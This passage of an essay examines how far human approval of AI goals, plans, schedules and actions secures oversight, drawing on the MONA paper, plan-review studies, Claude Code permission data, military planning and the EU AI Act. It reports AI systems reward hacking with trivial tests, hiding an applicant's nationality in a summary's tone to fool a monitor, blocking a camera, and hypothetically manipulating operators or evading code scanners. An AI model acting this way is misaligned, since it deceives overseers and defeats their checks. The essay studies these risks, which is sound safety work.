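Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objects in the comments on the dialogue that the same reasoning would apply to winning a chess game against a grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, starting a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. The argument is clearly wrong about chess, since chess programs search very effectively without trying to acquire anything. Ngo is willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, which leaves open whether it holds for curing cancer. He suspects that people are much better suited to pursuing power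 than to abstract thought, so a machine might surpass them at science while remaining worse at taking over the world.

Another commenter suggests that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how closely it involves the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated from the world, whereas starting a large company is hard and involves people at every stage. Ngo replies that this doesn't explain why the danger should begin at a particular level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Nobody in the exchange has an answer based on evidence.

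The commenter's suggestion is still useful to the charity, because "a plan to cure cancer" could mean very different things. Listing molecules to test in a simulation is fairly close to chess, but a plan that involves raising money, recruiting patients and persuading regulators offers many more opportunities to gain power or mislead people. The charity could divide the goal into narrow questions and leave the riskier parts of the plan to its own staff. It would then have to combine the answers itself, which may be the part it most needed help with.

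### Correcting a planner that tries to manipulate people

One reply to Yudkowsky is that people can correct an oracle when they see it producing manipulative plans. If the charity's plan includes bribing a regulator, the staff can reject it and the developers can change the oracle. If an agent carried out the plan itself, they might discover the bribe only after the regulator had taken it.

The correction also affects which plans the oracle produces next. At first it may look for plans that would cure cancer if someone carried them out. If developers penalise it whenever they notice manipulation, they are rewarding plans that people accept after reading them. This removes obvious manipulation but could favour forms that people miss. The optimiser's curse makes this worse if the oracle has compared thousands of plans.

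Ngo has asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would still be lethal in a system able to design nanotechnology. He argued that the effort would have to be so small that the system never completed a single thought about how to harm its operators. His argument is convincing if one successful manipulation is enough for a catastrophe. For a weaker oracle whose plans take years and pass through many hands, reducing that effort from 10% to 1% could be a real improvement.

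Drexler wants several independent systems to evaluate each plan, so that people don't have to find every problem themselves. Suppose each of three critics misses one harmful plan in ten. All three will miss the same plan only one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but they could still miss one in ten if they share the same blind spots, as critics trained on similar data may well do. Critics might also cooperate with the planner, though in *Reframing Superintelligence* Drexler claims that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. The coordination that METR found among agents in the attack on Hugging Face suggests that designers will have to test whether their critics act independently.

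### Training on approval instead of results

People might not need to recognise every harmful plan if training rewarded a system only for strategies whose usefulness they could see. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action at step *i* that maximises the expected value of

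*r<sub>i</sub>* + γ*r*<sub>*i*+1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>*i*+2</sub> + …

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward at that step and γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An action that earns nothing now can still be worth learning if it makes a large reward possible later. The system may discover a long strategy that no person would have thought of, including one that tricks whoever calculates the reward.

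MONA maximises only

*r<sub>i</sub><sup>I</sup>* + *r<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>*

where *r<sub>i</sub><sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward and *r<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>* is the overseer's approval. The overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to. The system can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only when the overseer considers the preparation useful. Preparing a trick earns nothing extra unless it also looks like good work.

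In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its code passed them easily but did badly on a hidden set of better tests. With MONA, the model received the same rewards, but the reward for the code no longer affected how it learned to write tests. Its code scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones.

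A second experiment divided the work in a way that resembles separating planning from action. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. Another model monitored the text and penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

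Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing wrong. The model had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but questioning the same figures when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the system's performance fell sharply. With MONA, the change made no difference, and the model did about as well as possible without the hidden information.

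The loan experiment suggests that dividing a task into roles isn't enough if training rewards the whole sequence for its final result. Each role had access only to the information it was supposed to have, and a monitor read everything that passed between them, but the summary still became a hidden channel. The experiment is weaker evidence that penalties teach systems to hide things. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still left the nationality out and encoded it in the tone. They think it did this because it was already reluctant to mention nationality before the training.

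The third experiment used a simple simulated grid. A program had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. Each box earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. The program could block the camera with one box and then put both in the hole. For example, if the intended solution took 10 steps and the trick took 30, the scores would be 0.90 and 1.70. The program learned the trick under ordinary training with a long enough horizon, but not under MONA. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the program needed to look more steps ahead to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate approval, the researchers could find a horizon long enough for good performance but too short for the trick.

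MONA depends on the overseer not using real outcomes. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers based approval of each summary on what happened when a fixed copy of the model used it to make a decision. The hidden information came back because summaries containing it led to better decisions. Asking experts to predict the outcome could have the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market in which traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders liked it.

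In these small demonstrations, the language tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed every task to contain a trick. In the programming experiment, they also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, because otherwise it would have had little left to learn. MONA removes one incentive for long deceptive strategies, but a model could still follow such a strategy because of something it learned elsewhere.

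### The oracle's plan as a single step

MONA can't prevent a system from getting a high reward for a single bad action. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. Their mathematical analysis shows that a system under MONA has no incentive to control later rewards but still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action.

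This is a serious limit for the charity. If the oracle delivers its whole plan in one answer, that answer is a single step, even if the plan covers ten years of work. Approval would reward the plan that looked best, and MONA would not stop the oracle from making a bad plan look good. The researchers advise keeping each step smaller than the smallest one that could do unacceptable harm, and small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. The charity would therefore have to approve the plan piece by piece, and understand its reasons for approving each piece at the time.

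The charity might then miss a cure for cancer, because it would reject an experiment that seemed pointless to every expert even if the cure depended on it. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would rarely if ever find such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it. The charity could ask a research team to study each proposal for months, which would let it approve a wider range of steps but make separating planning from action much slower.

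In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to justify the loss of performance, and recommended better monitoring first. They thought MONA might become necessary, though not sufficient, once developers could no longer rely on detecting or correcting their systems' tricks.

### What limits on time and money contain

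Drexler contrasts open-ended goals, which could motivate secret plans to gain power, with bounded tasks that have a fixed time and budget. A budget limits what a system can spend, but a system that has to treat as many patients as possible for £10 million would still benefit from any resource that isn't charged to its budget.

Suppose the charity's plan includes software that raises money online. If the budget covers only the charity's own account, each donation increases what the software can do. If it covers everything the software controls, someone has to decide what counts as control. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* warns that a system's definition of "resources" or of staying inside its box can change as it learns more about the world.

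Some harmful actions cost almost nothing. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, which is software that locks people's files until they pay. A spending limit would hardly affect this agent. A program that scanned outgoing code might catch the ransomware, but if developers trained the agent against that program, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it.

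Limits on individual tasks can also permit a great deal in total. Ten thousand tasks with a limit of £500 each can cost £5 million, and someone who approves them separately may not notice the total. The charity's staff can refuse an order, which a spending limit can't do, but they may miss the total too, because each of them may see only one reasonable request. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that a system with no power to act can still influence what people believe and which options they consider, and that people may gradually stop checking its advice.

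According to the same paper, restricting what a system can do is worthwhile but can't replace training it to have the right goals. A model that has learned to get results may also learn to get round the rules. Drexler doesn't rely on limits alone. He wants agents to act in small steps, with reports and audits, so that people can revise the plan as they go. In the charity's case, this would probably limit the damage more than the budget would, because the charity could stop a trial when the first patients became ill. It wouldn't help with a step that nobody can reverse. Publishing a way to make a virus infect new types of cell, for example, would cost almost nothing, so the budget wouldn't prevent it, and stopping the project the next day wouldn't remove the method from the computers of everyone who had downloaded it.

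## What human approval covers at each layer

When the charity's staff approve a step, they also let someone or something else decide whatever the step leaves open. How much is left open depends on whether they approved a goal, a plan or a schedule. The table compares these three kinds of approval with permission for a single action, which many language-model agents request as they work.

| What the person approves | What they see | What they can change | What they leave open |
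|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | A condition to bring about, perhaps with a priority and some limits | Add, drop or rank goals, or forbid certain means | Which actions the system takes, whose resources it uses and who has to wait |
| A candidate plan | The actions and their order, perhaps beside other plans and their scores | Edit the steps, pick another plan or ask for more | When each action starts, which equipment it gets and, often, what happens if a step fails |
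| A schedule | Start times and resources for each action | Move an action, swap its equipment or add a deadline | What happens when something runs late, and whether a different plan would have been better |
| A single action | The command that the agent is about to run | Allow it, refuse it or suggest another | What all the actions add up to |

Approving a schedule doesn't cover everything above it in the table. As in the toy-car factory, a schedule contains the actions and their times but doesn't show which parts of it were necessary.

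An approval can also go out of date. If a step fails and the system makes a new plan, the reviewer has approved only the old one, unless they agreed in advance to let the system replan.

### Evacuating two wards

Suppose a flood threatens a hospital, and the manager approves the instruction "evacuate both wards" with two vehicles. Each ward has eight patients and each vehicle holds four, so each vehicle has to make two trips. The drive to the nearest safe hospital takes 20 minutes each way. Patients in the south ward can leave immediately, but those in the north ward are on ventilators, and nurses need 15 minutes to prepare them, which they can do while the vehicles are away.

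| Minutes after approval | South ward first | North ward first |
|---|---|---|
| South ward leaves | 0 | 55 |
| North ward leaves | 40 | 15 |
| Last patients arrive | 60 | 75 |

Both schedules match what the manager approved. A scheduler that minimises the finishing time will send the south ward first, so the patients on ventilators will wait 40 minutes. Minimising the total time that patients wait to leave would give the same order, because that total is 320 minutes with the south ward first and 560 with the north ward first.

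Now suppose the ventilators have backup power for only 30 minutes. If the south ward goes first, eight patients will be without power for 10 minutes before they leave. A nurse may know about the 30-minute limit, but the scheduler can't account for it unless someone has put it in the model.

Requiring every patient in the north ward to leave by minute 30 would leave only the second schedule. Sending one vehicle to each ward wouldn't work, because four patients on ventilators would still be waiting at minute 40.

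The manager could get the same result by requiring the north ward to leave before the south ward, but the deadline is better because it expresses the reason for that order. If two more vehicles arrived, a scheduler with the deadline could send the south ward at once and the north ward 15 minutes later. With the fixed order, the south ward would have to wait unnecessarily.

Giving the north ward extra weight in the objective function would be less reliable. If the scheduler minimises total waiting time, it will put the north ward first only if a minute's wait there counts more than 2.2 times as much as a minute's wait in the south ward. A manager who doubled the weight might reasonably think this put the north ward first, but the scheduler would still make it wait.

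If the manager doesn't know about the power supply, the most useful question is "Which ward can wait, and for how long?" The system could prompt this question even if it has no information about ventilators. It would only have to detect that the instruction allows two schedules in which different people wait, then show the manager both. Asking might delay the first departure by a minute or two.

A system can't ask about every such choice, since most plans allow far too many schedules. It could give priority to choices that affect who bears a long delay or a serious risk. In Boston, for example, starting high schools later meant starting school earlier for many younger children, and officials could have put that choice to parents before adopting a timetable.

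The deadline doesn't settle what the system should do if no schedule can meet it, which would happen if the nurses needed 35 minutes to prepare the patients. The manager would have to say in advance whether the system should move the north ward as soon as it can, send the south ward in the meantime, or come back for a decision.

### Experiments on reviewing plans

A manager who sees the relevant plan or schedule might still approve it when it is bad. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people review the work of a language-model agent. The 248 participants, recruited online, used the agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models.

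The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither.

Three of the six tasks came with flawed plans. Between 79% and 97% of participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted each flawed one, depending on the task and group. Participants who could edit the plans were hardly better at judging when to trust a plan. Across all six tasks, trust matched plan quality about half the time in every group.

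Editing clearly improved one of the flawed plans but made all three good plans slightly worse, lowering their average quality from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale.

Two of the tasks show why it matters what people are allowed to review. One had a faulty plan, and the other had a good plan that the agent often carried out badly.

| Correct results (%) | No review | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
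|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades (fault in the plan) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Trip to Japan (fault in the execution) | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average of all six tasks | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The plan for the currency task put both trades in one step, but the agent performed only one action per step, so it left out a trade. People who reviewed only the actions could correct the trade it made but couldn't add the missing one. In the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who reviewed only the plan couldn't catch this mistake because the agent made it after their review.

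Most people missed the faults even when they could have fixed them. The best results were 13% for the currency task and 23% for the trip. Of the 717 top-rated plans, 235 still led to wrong results, mostly because the agent got a detail wrong or failed to produce a usable action.

He et al. conclude that reviewing actions helps more consistently than reviewing plans. The advantage is modest, since reviewing actions made a significant difference to correct results only in the trip task. Participants also had little at stake beyond a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. People might review more carefully if an agent were about to move their own money.

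*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype that combines both kinds of review. The system writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language and names the component that will carry out each step. The user can edit the plan, and the system doesn't act until they accept it. If the system later needs a new plan, it has to ask again, because the first approval doesn't cover it.

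Magentic-UI also asks permission for some individual actions. Its developers sorted actions by whether they can be undone. The system always asks before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling down a page. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

To measure the value of a user's help, the researchers had a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks on its own and 51.9% when the simulated user had a human-written plan for each question. It completed 42.6% when the simulated user had no such plan but ran on a stronger model. These results show that good information helps, but they are weak evidence about oversight. Real supervisors rarely have a worked solution, and the simulated user with the plans also had to supply the final answer in 18% of tasks.

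In a separate study, 12 people spent an hour with the system and ran three tasks at once. They often edited the plans, usually to add preferences that the system couldn't have known. Several thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, though some wanted to approve payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan when they had requested the change. One noticed that the system was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

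Together, the two projects suggest that people are better at adding what they want to a plan than at finding what is wrong with it. The manager in the evacuation could probably supply a deadline for the north ward if asked, but might not notice the problem in a tidy plan that didn't mention the power supply.

### Permission prompts and habitual consent

More approvals would leave fewer decisions open, but each request slows the work, and people who receive many requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this in which a research firm paid 1,053 testers to code in a test environment with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Partway through, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

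Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about damage. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it would make the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. The low stakes don't easily explain why people did worse later in a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. But testers who clicked through prompts without reading them may also have been more likely to reach 50.

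Usage data are consistent with habitual consent but can't show how many dangerous commands people miss. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they think harder about plans than about single commands. The rejection rate doesn't show whether they reject the right plans, since some users may have changed their minds or wanted a different approach, as in the Magentic-UI study.

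Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

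Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise, but in a different way. It argues that people don't need to approve every action as long as they can step in when it matters. This is a fair argument when the user is watching and can still undo a mistake. In the evacuation, a manager who noticed the problem when the vehicles reached the other hospital at minute 20 couldn't get them back before minute 40. Also, not every interruption is oversight. Users gave missing information or corrections in 32% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, but in 17% they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

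Another response is to require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that these make up 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API. At that rate, an agent would need approval for about four of every 500 actions. However, the estimate relies on Claude's classification of individual actions, and a series of reversible actions can have an irreversible result. Actions may also become harder to reverse over time. For example, a dispatcher can recall a vehicle much more easily after one minute than after twenty.

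The automated check avoids the delay and fatigue of human approval, but it covers a different kind of decision. It is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems outside the user's own. Sending the south ward first is an ordinary instruction to two drivers, so the check would be unlikely to block it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

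An agent can also stop on its own. When Claude Code does so, the most common reason, at 35%, is to offer the user a choice between approaches, much as a hospital scheduling system might ask which ward can wait. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

The objection therefore applies to long series of similar prompts, but it applies less to a few questions about choices that affect people differently. A manager could approve the evacuation plan once, add the deadline for the north ward, and hear from the system again only if it couldn't meet that deadline.

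### Courses of action in military planning

Armies have formal procedures for approving plans in stages. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) describes the US Army's procedure at the time. A unit receives its mission from the headquarters above it and assesses the terrain, the enemy and its own forces. Its staff then develop several courses of action, which are candidate plans giving the type of operation and its approximate timing.

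Next, the staff analyse each course by imagining the unit's first action, the enemy's reaction and the unit's response. They also draw up a "synchronization matrix", a table of what each unit will do and when. They score the courses on criteria the commander specified, and the commander selects the highest-rated one, refines it and issues orders.

This procedure includes timing in the comparison before the commander approves anything. If the hospital manager had used it, the options would have included "south ward first, north ward leaves at minute 40" and "north ward first, south ward leaves at minute 55". The manager would also have had to choose the criteria in advance, which might have raised the question of who could safely wait.

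The commander's approval still leaves much undecided, because the tasks in one unit's plan become the goals of the units below it. For example, a brigade might assign a battalion to hold a bridge in its plan, and the battalion would then need its own plan and schedule for doing so.

In practice, staffs often departed from this procedure, according to the National Research Council, which draws on Fallesen's 1993 review of hundreds of studies and reports. They often didn't produce several options. When they did produce three, people sometimes called them the "best", the "look-alike" and the "throw-away". Staffs frequently skipped the war game or did it superficially, kept poor records of their assumptions, and often didn't show the finished plan to the commander for a final review.

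A commander who chooses between a serious plan and two weak ones has formally approved a course of action, but the staff have made most of the decision. The resulting plans may not have been worse. Fallesen found one study in which deciding early did no harm and another in which it led to better solutions. Some commanders thought the choice of course mattered less than how well the unit planned the details and carried them out. If they were right, a commander with limited time might do better to review the timing of one reasonable plan than to compare three outlines.

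Software can now produce the options. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews a sample of mostly American systems that support military decisions, and finds that many products do not clearly separate describing a situation, planning a response and predicting the result. In some demonstrations of language-model products, a single assistant identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, suggests courses of action and sends commands to an uncrewed vehicle.

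Such a product makes it easy to approve more than intended. An officer who accepts the assistant's description of the enemy, for example, may also be accepting the assumptions behind its plans. Probasco and colleagues recommend limiting each system to a defined set of tested tasks. They are also wary of predictions about human behaviour, because few battle models have ever been adequately validated, except those based on physics. A plan's predicted chance of success may therefore look more reliable than it is.

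The US Air Force has compared software with human planners in a series of experiments called DASH. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) describes DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in August 2025. The Air Force reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams working without it. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour.

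That is about 300 options per problem. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each option would need 50 hours to read one program's output. According to Breaking Defense (2025), not all of the options would have worked, and Major General Robert Claude said people would have to check them "for the foreseeable future".

DASH 3 followed in September 2025. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that software produced courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of those from the best system were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met the same standard. These initial figures come from the organisation that ran the trial and compare the best of several programs with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026)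 adds that Air Force training doesn't usually cover the kind of scenario used, which may have put the people at a disadvantage.

If the result holds up, checking whether plans are workable may become a smaller part of the reviewer's job. The reviewer would still have to choose between them, because a workable plan can expose the wrong unit to danger. The software in DASH 3 already took fuel, time limits and routes into account, so an officer who approved one of its courses of action would also be approving parts of a schedule. If a program generates 300 workable options, a person can realistically compare only a few, and the selection of those few settles much of the decision.

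### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the human oversight rules in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

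- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor its operation
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state

For certain systems that identify people remotely from their physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

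Article 14 refers only to a system's "output" and "operation", without distinguishing between goals, plans and schedules, so what a person can override depends on what the system produces. If an evacuation system counted as high-risk and its output was a timetable, the manager would have to be able to reject the timetable. If the system showed the manager only a plan and sent the timetable straight to the drivers, it would be less clear whether the article required this. The duties to monitor the system and understand its limitations could support a demand to see who has to wait, but the article doesn't explicitly require the system to show this or to offer another schedule.

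The right to stop the system wouldn't solve the problem either. Halting the evacuation at minute 20 would leave the patients on ventilators in the ward with 10 minutes of power. A safe state for this system would have to include a way to get them out, so its designers would need to think about the order of departure well before anyone stopped the system.

Article 14 addresses habitual consent by naming automation bias, but it requires only that people be able to remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and the Claude Code experiment gives this criticism some support. If people refuse fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, reducing the number of prompts may help more than a warning. That number depends partly on how an employer sets up the system and how long its staff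 use it, which the provider may not control.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, with a 2028 deadline for other high-risk systems.
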